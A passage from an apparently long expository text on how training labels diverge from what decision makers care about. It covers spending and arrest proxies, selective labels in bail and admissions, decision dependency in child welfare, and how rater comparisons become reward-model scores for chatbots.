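Spending on a patient's care is the sum of many people's decisions, so it is not a direct measure of the patient's health. Patients decide whether to see a doctor, which depends on transport, child care, time off work and trust. Doctors decide whether to order a test, refer the patient to a specialist or operate. Insurers decide which treatments to cover and what to pay for them. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they got treatment late.

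Some of these decisions involve values. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor, and studies in which doctors judged Black patients' tolerance of pain differently. If a doctor treats one person's pain as less urgent than another's, spending changes even though the illness is the same, and a model trained on spending transmits the doctor's view. But spending also falls when a patient misses an appointment because there is no bus, which doesn't reflect anyone's opinion of the patient. Spending combines both kinds of effect, and the study could not separate them.

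A spending label also gives an expensive illness more weight than an equally harmful one that is cheap to treat. The manufacturer could defend this, because one aim of the programme was to save money, and for that purpose spending is close to the construct itself. But avoidable spending would have been a better label even for a hospital that cared only about its budget, because such programmes mostly work by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care.

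### Arrests and child removals

Other proxies are official decisions treated as outcomes. COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition counts people who commit crimes but escape arrest as successes and people arrested by mistake as failures.

Researchers have long known that arrests are a poor measure of drug and traffic offences, because police choose where to look for them and arrest members of racial minorities more often. Many therefore preferred to study arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested whether arrests are a good measure of violent crime, using offences that police in 16 US states recorded from 2007 to 2016. The records gave the offender's race even when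 police made no arrest. Police arrested 56% of White offenders and 42% of Black offenders. The gap was wider for robbery (36% against 19%) than for murder (73% against 67%).

Most of the racial gap in arrest rates came from differences between places. In Memphis, 89% of the people who committed simple assaults were Black, and 26% of the assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, 57% were Black, and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. If two people, one in each city, both have a 20% chance of committing an assault, their chances of being arrested for it are about 5% in Memphis and 11% in Nashville. A model trained on arrests would therefore rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous.

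In these data, arrest labels would understate the risk from Black offenders relative to White ones, which is the opposite of the usual expectation. This doesn't simply benefit Black people, because most assault victims are of the same race as the offender. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that communities with good reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. If the first explanation is right, the label contains a judgment about which victims matter, but the data aren't enough to establish which is right. They also exclude unreported crimes, and when Fogliato and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of race statistically, even its direction depended on which incidents they included.

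Comparing one tool with another would not expose the problem. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests, and that this agreement would give false reassurance about all of them.

Child protection raises the same difficulty. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. It estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. Critics object that this predicts what caseworkers and judges will do, not whether anyone is hurting the child. Under this measure, a child whose abuse goes unnoticed counts as safe, and a child removed because officials mistook poverty for neglect counts as maltreated. *Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, lists child welfare among the fields where staff who work with the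 predictions have worried about a gap between labels and goals.

Removal also depends on how officials weigh the harm of separating a family against the harm of leaving a child in danger. If they demand less evidence before removing a child from a poor family, poor families will get higher scores for the same risk. But removal is a drastic step that a court has to review, so it is a stricter sign of danger than a hotline call. Hospital records of children's injuries can be used to test both arguments, since child protection staff do not create them.

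### One word, two quantities

Sometimes the label appears to be exactly what the user wants. In the 1990s, a team that included the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

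The death records were accurate, and death was the outcome the doctors cared about. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that the model estimated how likely patients were to die with the care that people like them usually received, while the doctors wanted to know how likely patients were to die if everyone received the same care. A hospital that followed the model would have given low priority to the kinds of patients who had survived because they received high priority.

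Tal calls this mismatch between the variable that decision makers have in mind and the one that the labels record target specification bias. Better data do not correct it. The lower death rate among patients with asthma was real, so a model trained on more complete records would only have learned it more precisely. He recommends that developers use what they know about causes to estimate the quantity users mean, and report accuracy relative to that quantity. Scientists do something similar when they work out what a clock or thermometer would show without outside influences.

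The recommendation is harder to follow in medicine than in physics. "The same care" might mean intensive care, an ordinary ward or no treatment, and each could rank the patients differently. Tal accepts that doctors may need several such predictions. None of them appears in any file, so their accuracy depends on assumptions about what would have happened.

### When a proxy is good enough

Developers cannot avoid these problems by giving up proxies, because they would have nothing left to predict. Even the number of chronic illnesses, the better label in the healthcare study, is a proxy, because the records include only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illnesses than White patients, the true gap was wider than 26%.

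Many uses, moreover, require only that a model put people in the right order. If the health system in the example had spent 50 per unit of need on everyone, the scores would have been lower but the ranking would have been correct. In general, suppose that

proxy = a + b × construct + error,

where b is above zero, a and b are the same for everyone, and the errors average zero among people with the same features. Whoever has the higher expected value of the proxy then also has the higher expected value of the construct, so a model that predicts the proxy well ranks people correctly. Random error does no harm except that the developer needs more data. The hospital example breaks the condition because b is 100 for some patients and 70 for others. Arrests break it because b differs between Memphis and Nashville, and citations do the same as a measure of research quality if some fields cite more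 than others.

The relationship between need and spending also has to be a straight line, or close to one. Suppose spending rises with the square of need. A patient who will certainly have a need of 5 has an expected cost of 25. A second patient, with an even chance of a need of 8 or 0, has a lower expected need, 4, but a higher expected cost, 32, so a model that predicts spending will rank the second patient first. A hospital that thinks severe illness is much worse than moderate illness might want this ranking, but it should choose it deliberately.

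A decision threshold requires the probability of the real outcome, so a correct ranking isn't enough. A judge who would detain anyone with more than a 10% chance of committing an assault cannot apply that rule to the chance of arrest, even within a single city.

Developers can check whether a proxy meets these conditions if they have the real outcome for some cases. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to do this. The software tests ranking separately from calibration, because developers can often correct a proxy's calibration afterwards but have to replace or retrain one that ranks people badly. It can also repeat the tests within subgroups, since a proxy may pass for the whole population but fail for part of it. In four of the six uses the paper describes in detail, Meta found a proxy good enough to use, sometimes after a correction, and in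 the other two it rejected every candidate.

Such a check can be simple. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who estimated children's reading ability from their first lesson on a learning platform, then compared the estimates with proper test scores from the few schools that could supply them. The estimates didn't match the scores perfectly, but they were good enough for deciding whether new lesson material helped weak readers. The data scientist would have wanted a stricter standard for university admissions.

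The cases with real outcomes also have to resemble the rest. Darmon and colleagues can give more weight to types of cases that are scarce in the sample, but not to types that are missing. This is a serious obstacle for the invented college, which can compare grades with graduation only for the 400 applicants it admitted.

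## Outcomes known only under the old decisions

Earlier decisions can affect what a model learns from an outcome, even when that outcome is exactly what people care about and is accurately recorded. They determine who has an outcome on record, which is why the invented college has selective labels. They can also change the outcome itself, as intensive care did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

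Guerdan and colleagues connect these problems to two kinds of decision. Some organisations hand out opportunities, such as loans or places at a college, and want to know how a person would do with one. Others intervene to prevent harm, for example with tutoring or medical treatment, and want to know how a person would do without the intervention. In both cases the records lack the answer for many past cases.

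### Bail and the missing outcomes

Of the 400 students the college admitted, 75% graduated. The files don't show how many of the 600 rejected applicants would have graduated, so the rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 30% (if none of them would have) to 90% (if all of them would have).

One way to fill the gap is to assume that rejected applicants would have done as well as admitted applicants with similar files. This works if the files contain everything the tutors based their decisions on. But if the tutors also held interviews and turned away people who seemed unmotivated, the applicants they admitted were better than rejected applicants with the same marks. A model trained on the admitted students will then overestimate how well new applicants would do.

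The best-known attempt to deal with this problem concerns bail. Soon after an arrest, American judges decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The city's judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. They released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. Nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have missed one if released.

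The researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates from a defendant's age, current charges and criminal record. It gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56.3% of those released did miss court. These releases look like mistakes, but they could also reflect a value judgment. A judge who thinks it is terrible to jail someone who has not been convicted might know the risk and accept it.

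Differences between judges help separate these explanations. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. If they differed only in their thresholds, a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, and then the riskiest of the people the lenient judge releases. Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed more people than the most lenient group. All of these extra people could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The rest had lower predicted risk. A difference in thresholds can't explain this, so the judges must have ranked defendants differently from the model.

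*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) turned these differences into a general test called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge with similar cases releases 70, and 12 miss court. To compare a model with the strict judge, we start with the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 with the highest predicted risk. If 9 of those 20 missed court, then 9 of the remaining 70 did too. The model does better than the strict judge, who also released 70 but had 12 miss court. The comparison uses only recorded outcomes.

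In New York, the stricter judges' jailing rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of the most lenient group of judges, and they reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. By jailing people in the model's order, they could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points.

Contraction can show what would happen if a court jailed more people than its most lenient judge does, but not what would happen if it released people whom that judge jailed. The study's most famous estimates depend on such releases. They are about 25% fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail, or about 42% fewer people in jail with the same number of missed dates. To get them, the researchers assigned jailed defendants the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. If judges had noticed real signs of danger in the courtroom, such as a defendant's manner, these estimates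 would be too optimistic.

Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see. They also trained a second model to copy the judges' release decisions, and it outperformed the judges, much as Goldberg's models outperformed his psychologists. Whatever the judges saw beyond the file seems to have made their decisions worse on average. In another study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations did worse than the algorithm would have. The other 10% suggest that human discretion can sometimes help.

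Some missing outcomes are harder to fill in because no similar cases have known outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even if the data include everything the experts knew. They propose that where experts nearly always make the same decision about a type of case, that decision should be used as the missing label. This is sensible if experts agree because the answer is obvious, but they may also agree because they share a prejudice or a goal, which the method would then record as an outcome. Cowgill's worry about experts who are too consistent also applies here.

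The problem persists with newer systems. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as the core difficulty in testing AI in fields where people currently trust only humans to decide, because the test data come from the decisions the AI is meant to improve.

### What judges may want besides a low failure rate

A model can prevent more missed court dates than judges do without making better decisions. Suppose a judge releases a mother with a 40% risk of missing court because nobody else can look after her children, and jails a man with a 30% risk. If the only label is whether a defendant came to court, the judge will seem to have ranked the two wrongly, but may have estimated both risks accurately and released the mother for her children's sake.

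Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias and checked two versions of it. Judges might have been trying to avoid racial disparities, or they might have cared most about violent crime. Neither possibility seems to explain the model's advantage. A suitable version of the model's ranking could reduce missed court dates, the jail population and racial disparities together. The gains also extended to every category of crime, including the most serious. The researchers got similar results for 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, where most judges had to consider new crimes as well as missed court dates.

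These checks cover only goals that appear in the data, and the children in the example don't appear there. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law makes the decision depend on a prediction and leaves the judge few other goals. They warn that sentencing looks similar but is different. When choosing a sentence, a judge may consider retribution, deterrence and remorse as well as the chance of another crime, so a model that predicts reoffending better than the judge doesn't show that the judge chose the wrong sentence. College admission is closer to sentencing than to bail in this respect.

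### When help changes the outcome

Suppose a child protection office has records of 100 families that look the same on file. Staff investigated 60 of them and offered help where they found problems, and 6 of those families had a bad outcome. Staff left the other 40 alone, and 12 of those had a bad outcome. Every family has an outcome on record, so no labels are missing. The recorded risk is 18%.

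A call worker who has to decide whether to investigate a new family of this kind needs a different number, which is the risk if nobody investigates. Statisticians write Y for the recorded outcome and Y(0) for the outcome a case would have without intervention. With X for the features on file, a model trained in the usual way estimates

E[Y | X],

the average recorded outcome among cases with those features. The call worker needs

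E[Y(0) | X],

the average outcome if the office had left all of them alone. Among the 40 families it did leave alone, the risk was 30%. If the other 60 were no different, then 30% is the answer, and the usual model understates the danger because it treats the results of the office's help as a feature of the families. This is decision dependency: earlier decisions changed the outcomes that the model learns from.

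There are two standard ways to estimate the right quantity, which Zhang and Coston (2026) set out in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, a study of whether language models notice the problem when they build predictors. Let T be 1 if the office intervened and 0 if it did not. One formula uses only the cases that the office left alone:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

For the families, this is 12/40, or 30%. The other formula keeps everyone but gives each case a weight, w:

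E[Y(0) | X] = E[wY | X].

The weight is zero if the office intervened. Otherwise it is 1/p₀(X), where p₀(X) is the probability that the office leaves alone a case with those features. Here that probability is 0.4, so each family left alone has a weight of 2.5. The 12 bad outcomes therefore count as 30 out of 100, which is again 30%.

Both formulas assume ignorability and overlap. Ignorability means that, among cases with the same features, the decision to intervene is unrelated to how the case would have gone without intervention. Overlap means that, for every kind of case, the office left at least some alone. Both formulas also assume that the recorded outcome of a case left alone is its Y(0), and that helping one family doesn't change what happens to another.

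Ignorability is the assumption most likely to fail, and the data can't show whether it has. Suppose call workers chose the 60 families because the callers sounded frightened, and half of those families would have had a bad outcome without help. The true risk would then be (30 + 12)/100, or 42%, but the office's records would be the same.

If overlap fails, there may be nothing to estimate from. If doctors had sent every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care, the data would contain no similar patients who received ordinary care, and 12/40 would become 0/0.

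Decision dependency can change the order in which a model ranks people. Suppose the office saw another 100 families, of a kind it seldom investigated. It investigated 10 of them, and 1 had a bad outcome. Of the 90 it left alone, 18 had a bad outcome. The risk without help is 20% for these families, well below the 30% for the first kind. But their recorded risk is 19%, slightly above the first kind's 18%, so a model trained on recorded outcomes would rank the second kind first for investigation.

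If the office investigated the first kind more often because its staff thought those children mattered more, the model reverses their value judgment. The families they prioritized now look safe, so a new office that relied on the model would protect them less. If the old staff had treated both kinds alike, the recorded ranking would have been correct.

### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

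*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this matters using more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, each with over 1,000 features. The intervention was a decision to investigate, and the outcome was another call about the child within six months. The county's own tool uses removal from home as its outcome. The paper did not, because officials can only remove a child after an investigation, so the data contain no removals for families who were not investigated.

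They trained one model on every call and its recorded outcome, and another only on the calls that staff had not investigated. The first model looked better on the usual test, which compares predictions with recorded outcomes. But that test has the same fault as the first model. It counts a family as a false alarm if an investigation removed a real danger.

Coston and colleagues therefore used a method called doubly robust estimation. It starts with a prediction of each family's outcome without an investigation, s₀(X), and corrects it with the prediction's errors on the families left alone:

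estimate = average of [s₀(X) + w(Y − s₀(X))].

Suppose someone wrongly predicted a risk of 25% for each of the 100 families above. They would expect 10 bad outcomes among the 40 left alone, but there were 12. With a weight of 2.5, the two extra cases add 5 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 30%. If the prediction is right and the weight is wrong, the prediction errors cancel and the estimate is still 30%. The method works if either the prediction or the weight is right, although it still relies on ignorability and overlap. By this test, the model trained on uninvestigated calls was more accurate, and the usual model underestimated the risk.

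Later decisions by social workers supported the new test. The model trained on uninvestigated calls produced roughly the expected order, with the highest scores for children whom officials eventually removed from home and the lowest for families that staff never investigated. The usual model rated more cases as high-risk among the uninvestigated families than in any other group. If the county had still investigated about half of all calls but used the usual model to select them, it would have missed nearly half of the cases that ended in removal, compared with 27% using the other model.

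The agreement shows that the second model is closer to what the county's staff considered dangerous. Social workers' decisions are not an independent measure of danger, for the same reasons that removal is a disputed label. A repeat call is also a proxy, since it depends on whether a neighbour or teacher calls.

Fairness checks can go wrong in the same way. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only boys receive it, and everyone who receives it passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed. In the hotline data, the better model seemed badly calibrated by race when the researchers tested it against recorded outcomes, because staff were more likely to investigate calls about Black families. When they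 used the doubly robust test, they found it well calibrated for both Black and White families.

An office with a perfect estimate of Y(0) would still have to make a value judgment. Suppose help would reduce one family's risk from 30% to 10% and another's from 40% to 38%. An office that wants to prevent as much harm as possible will choose the first family, while one that wants to reach the families in greatest danger will choose the second. Coston and colleagues built their tests around finding the riskiest cases because that is standard practice in child protection. They note that an office that wants to prevent the most harm would need different measures of success.

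### One prejudice and three labels

People often call these problems "bias in, bias out". *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) showed that the same prejudice can bias a model in opposite directions, depending on the label it learns to predict. The paper's main example is police who search pedestrians for contraband, such as drugs or weapons. The officers search anyone who seems likely enough to be carrying contraband, but they apply a lower threshold to Black people. They also notice things that the database doesn't record, such as how nervous someone looks.

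Take 100 White and 100 Black pedestrians with identical records. In each group, 50 are visibly nervous and have a 40% chance of carrying contraband, and 50 are calm and have a 10% chance. The true rate is therefore 25% for both groups. Suppose officers search White people if the chance is at least 30% and Black people if it is at least 10%. They will then search only the nervous White pedestrians, but all the Black ones:

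| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 50 | 100 |
| Found with contraband | 20 | 25 |
| Risk if the label is the search | 50% | 100% |
| Risk if the label is contraband, among people searched | 40% | 25% |
| Risk if the label is contraband, with everyone not searched counted as clean | 20% | 25% |

A model that predicts searches reproduces the officers' prejudice in full. A model that predicts contraband among people searched ranks White pedestrians as more dangerous, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. If the developer keeps everyone in the data and assumes that people whom officers didn't search were carrying no contraband, the model again reproduces the officers' prejudice.

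When officers lower their threshold for a search, each person they add is less likely to be carrying contraband than anyone they were already searching. This lowers the average success rate, which explains the reversal. More prejudiced officers apply a lower threshold to Black pedestrians and search more of them, so the model learns a lower success rate for those searches.

The same effect also occurs when the decision grants an opportunity. The college that set a higher threshold for applicants who needed a bursary admitted unusually strong ones. A model trained on its admissions decisions ranks poorer applicants lower, but a model trained on graduation among admitted students may rank them higher than richer applicants with the same marks. The second model's predictions for poorer applicants are too high, which happens to help the people the tutors had held back. If the tutors had deliberately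 favoured poorer applicants, the second model could underestimate them.

This result explains why Cowgill's tipping point exists. His company counted applicants it never interviewed as failures, as in the last row of the table, and the tipping point appears because this label also counts how often the screener said no. In his theoretical example, a model that learned only from interviewed candidates would have chosen the unfamiliar type, however rarely the screener had picked it, because its pass rate was 60% and the other type's was 20%.

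The label in the last row is common in medicine. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) study data in which patients who never had a diagnostic test count as healthy. If doctors test one group less often than another, a model can learn that the less-tested group is healthier.

Rambachan and Roth limit the reversal to certain conditions. Officers must know something relevant that the model doesn't, because otherwise a lower threshold would not change the average outcome among people with the same file. The recorded outcome must be accurate, which it would not be if officers planted evidence on some people or ignored it on others. The model must also know each person's race or be able to infer it fully. If it can infer race only partly, the effect can go either way. The conclusion may not hold for other forms of prejudice, such as a false stereotype.

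They illustrated the theory with New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for a stop as the information hidden from the model, then deleted some of the searches to imitate different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice grew, fewer Black people appeared in the half rated riskier when the label was whether contraband was found, recorded only for people who were searched. More appeared there with either of the other labels. The simulation used the threshold rule that the theory assumes, so it shows that the effect can occur with realistic records but does not show that New York's actual police data favour Black people.

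### When a model produces its own labels

Once an organisation uses a model to make decisions, the model also determines which outcomes the next version will learn from. Suppose the college has admitted 400 applicants of a familiar type, 60% of whom graduated, and 5 of an unfamiliar type, 2 of whom graduated. The true graduation rate for the unfamiliar type is 70%, but a group of 5 would still produce 2 or fewer graduates about 16% of the time. A model trained on these records estimates the unfamiliar type's graduation rate at 40% and admits only familiar applicants. The next year's new data therefore cover only familiar applicants, and the estimate for the unfamiliar type stays at 40%.

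The opposite mistake corrects itself. If all 5 had happened to graduate, the college would have admitted more such applicants and soon found that the rate was 70%. Retraining therefore tends to remove errors in people's favour and preserve errors against them. Groups that past decision makers mostly excluded are most at risk of these lasting errors, because a model has few cases from which to learn about them.

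In policing, the label is often recorded crime, which can rise because police patrol an area more. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol records 10 offences a day wherever it goes. North happens to have 11 offences on file and South 10, so a program that sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime chooses North. After ten days North has 111 and South still has 10. The records now make North look far more dangerous, and the gap widens every day. Counting offences per patrol would stop this loop, since a patrol would record 10 a day in either district. But if South's crime later rose to 20 offences a day, nobody would find out until a patrol went there.

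### Trying uncertain candidates on purpose

The remedy is to make some decisions partly for what they will teach. Li and colleagues built this into their recruitment model. A conventional model interviews the candidates with the highest predicted chance of being hired. Theirs adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty term is larger for candidates whose features are rare in the data. Suppose one candidate has a predicted chance of 12% and an uncertainty of 1%, and another has 10% and 3%. Their scores are about 14% and 16%, so the second gets the interview. The uncertainty term shrinks as results come in, and if candidates with those features do badly, the model stops choosing them.

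Li and colleagues trained both models on the firm's applicants from 2016 and 2017, then let them choose among nearly 40,000 who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. Each model received new results after every 100 applicants. They compared the models with the firm's recruiters, holding the number of interviews the same:

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen whom the firm would hire |
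|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model produced about five fewer hires for every 100 interviews than the conventional model, but it still did far better than the recruiters. In theory it should eventually overtake the conventional model because it learns more, but 16 months of data did not show this. The benefit of exploring should be largest when past data are scarce or the world is changing. When Li and colleagues simulated changes in the quality of applicants over time, the exploring model learned about these changes more effectively.

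The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models selected. Li and colleagues used a version of the weighting formula above, which requires ignorability. That assumption is more believable here than in a courtroom, because recruiters saw only what applicants entered online and never met them. The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could use differences in leniency, as in the bail studies. Applicants selected by strict recruiters did no better than those selected by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting hidden talent.

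This may also explain why the conventional model showed no sign of bias reversal. Li and colleagues trained it only on people the firm had interviewed. Labels limited in this way can produce a reversal, but the model selected less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters had. A reversal requires decision makers to have useful information that the model lacks, and these recruiters apparently had little.

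The test also wasn't a full trial of exploration, because the model could learn only from applicants the firm had interviewed. If it wanted to interview 50 theatre graduates and the firm had interviewed 5 of them, it could learn from only those 5. The label was still whether the firm decided to hire the candidate and the candidate accepted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers may be biased in that decision. Exploration can't correct that bias, just as noise couldn't when Cowgill's interviewers were biased.

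The multiplier of 1.96 is a statistical convention, but it sets how much an organisation gives up now to learn something for later. A recruiter who explores too much wastes some staff time on interviews. A court that explores has to release defendants it would otherwise have jailed, and other people may become their victims. A child protection office doesn't know how the families it has always helped would do without help, and it could find out only by withholding help from some of them.

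## Raters' judgments and the reward models trained on them

A chatbot's answers rarely have a recorded outcome like graduation or a missed court date. If a user asks how to deal with a difficult boss, usually nobody finds out whether the advice helped. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a score to any answer to any prompt. They then use these scores to train the chatbot, so the reward model becomes the chatbot's success criterion.

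### From a choice to a score

A language model writes two or more answers to a prompt, such as a request for advice. A rater picks the best one, and the developer stores the prompt with the chosen and the rejected answer. Each record is a preference label, like the tutor's ranking of Cole above Baker.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, r, and that the chance of a rater picking answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

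P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 0.5 probability of winning. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B. When many people rate the same pair, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the ratio of votes. If 60 out of 100 raters pick A, the gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41.

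The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also limit how far the chatbot can drift from the model they started with. In the form given by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the ideal result is

new probability = old probability × e^(β·r) / Z.

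β sets how strongly training follows the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one blunt and one gentle. The starting model gives each half the time, and 60 out of 100 raters prefer the blunt one. With β = 1, the trained chatbot gives the blunt answer 60% of the time, which matches the vote. That rises to 88% with β = 5 and 98% with β = 10. The 40 raters who preferred the gentle answer then have almost no influence on what the chatbot writes. Similarly, a model of the panel's scores never gave applicants with foreign names the lucky breaks they sometimes got from the panel.

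Many later projects skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies have published about six families of models. The chatbot then contains the scores implicitly, so the problems described below still arise.

### What a single score leaves out

A rater may pick an answer because it is accurate, kind or longer. The record doesn't include the reason, so the reward model learns whatever the chosen answers tend to have in common. Software can describe some of these patterns afterwards, but it can't recover each rater's reason.

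The score also depends on how many raters prefer an answer, not on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 95 out of 100 raters choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, although none of them cares much. The gap in scores is ln(95/5), or 2.94. In another pair, one answer recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Sixty raters notice and are appalled, while the other 40 choose that answer because it is easier to read. This gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41, so the reward model penalizes the spelling mistake about seven times as much as the dangerous dose.

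Some developers have asked raters how strong their preferences were. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic did so for its 2022 dataset, but left out the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta recorded four degrees of preference and trained its reward models to leave a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was stronger. Meta's method keeps some information about the strength of preferences, although one rater's "significantly better" may be another's "slightly better".

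A reward model's scores also obscure disagreement among raters. A vote of 60 to 40 might come from 100 people who found the choice difficult, or from two groups with firm and opposite values, and the score is the same in both cases. Sometimes no set of scores can represent the votes. If three raters rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The best-fitting scores for the three answers are equal, so the reward model predicts that either answer in a pair has a 50% chance of winning, although each pair had a clear winner.

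### Who the raters were and what they compared

The fullest descriptions of how companies collected comparisons date from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis found the following in documents from three of them:

| | OpenAI (InstructGPT, 2022) | Anthropic (2022) | Meta (Llama 2, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors, 53% of them in Southeast Asia and 17% in the US; three-quarters under 35 | US crowdworkers, 68% White, most with degrees | No numbers or backgrounds given |
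| Selection | Partly by agreement with the developers' own ratings | The most prolific workers, with no test of agreement | Tests of writing and of agreement with guidelines, possibly only for people who wrote example answers |
| Source of prompts | Mostly users of OpenAI's platform | The raters themselves | The raters themselves |
| Answers compared | Four to nine, in a ranking | Two | Two |
| Treatment of ties or weak preferences | Ties dropped | Weakest dropped, the rest counted equally | Smaller gaps for weaker preferences |

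Values enter at each of these steps. OpenAI screened raters partly by whether they agreed with its researchers about sensitive content and about which answers were better. This excludes careless people, but also careful people with different values, so the remaining raters agree with each other more than a wider group would. The researchers acknowledged that the model reflected their own preferences and those of a specific group of people, not human values in general.

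Raters also need to know which goal to put first when two conflict. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and collected comparisons for the two goals separately. For harmlessness, raters tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and then marked the more harmful of two answers. Raters did not decide how much help was worth how much harm. The developers made that judgment later, when they adjusted how much each set of comparisons counted.

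The answers raters can choose from shape preference data as much as the raters do. If a model always responds to questions about euthanasia with the same cautious paragraph, raters cannot express a preference for a franker reply. Preference data depend on what an earlier model could and would write, just as the outcomes in a bank's or a court's records depend on whom earlier decision makers gave loans or released.

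Companies have since become much less open about this. Chalkidis found that, as of September 2025, the latest reports from OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain whether the companies still used human comparisons or how they used them. Meta had said that models generated most of its training data for Llama 3. Developers increasingly have a language model compare or revise answers, often according to a written specification of good behaviour. That model may have learned from earlier raters, so their values can remain after the company stops employing raters. Chalkidis's survey covers only public documents, and companies may keep better records privately.

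### How much the choice of raters matters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied how preferences vary between people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The scores show how strongly participants felt, which a simple choice between answers would not, though people may use the scale differently.

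Almost all participants wanted models to be factual, fluent and helpful. On average, they rated the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100. Their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their own values varied much more and averaged 54.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of the regional differences may therefore reflect what people asked about. But individuals' ratings also differed when they had asked practically the same thing, such as whether God exists.

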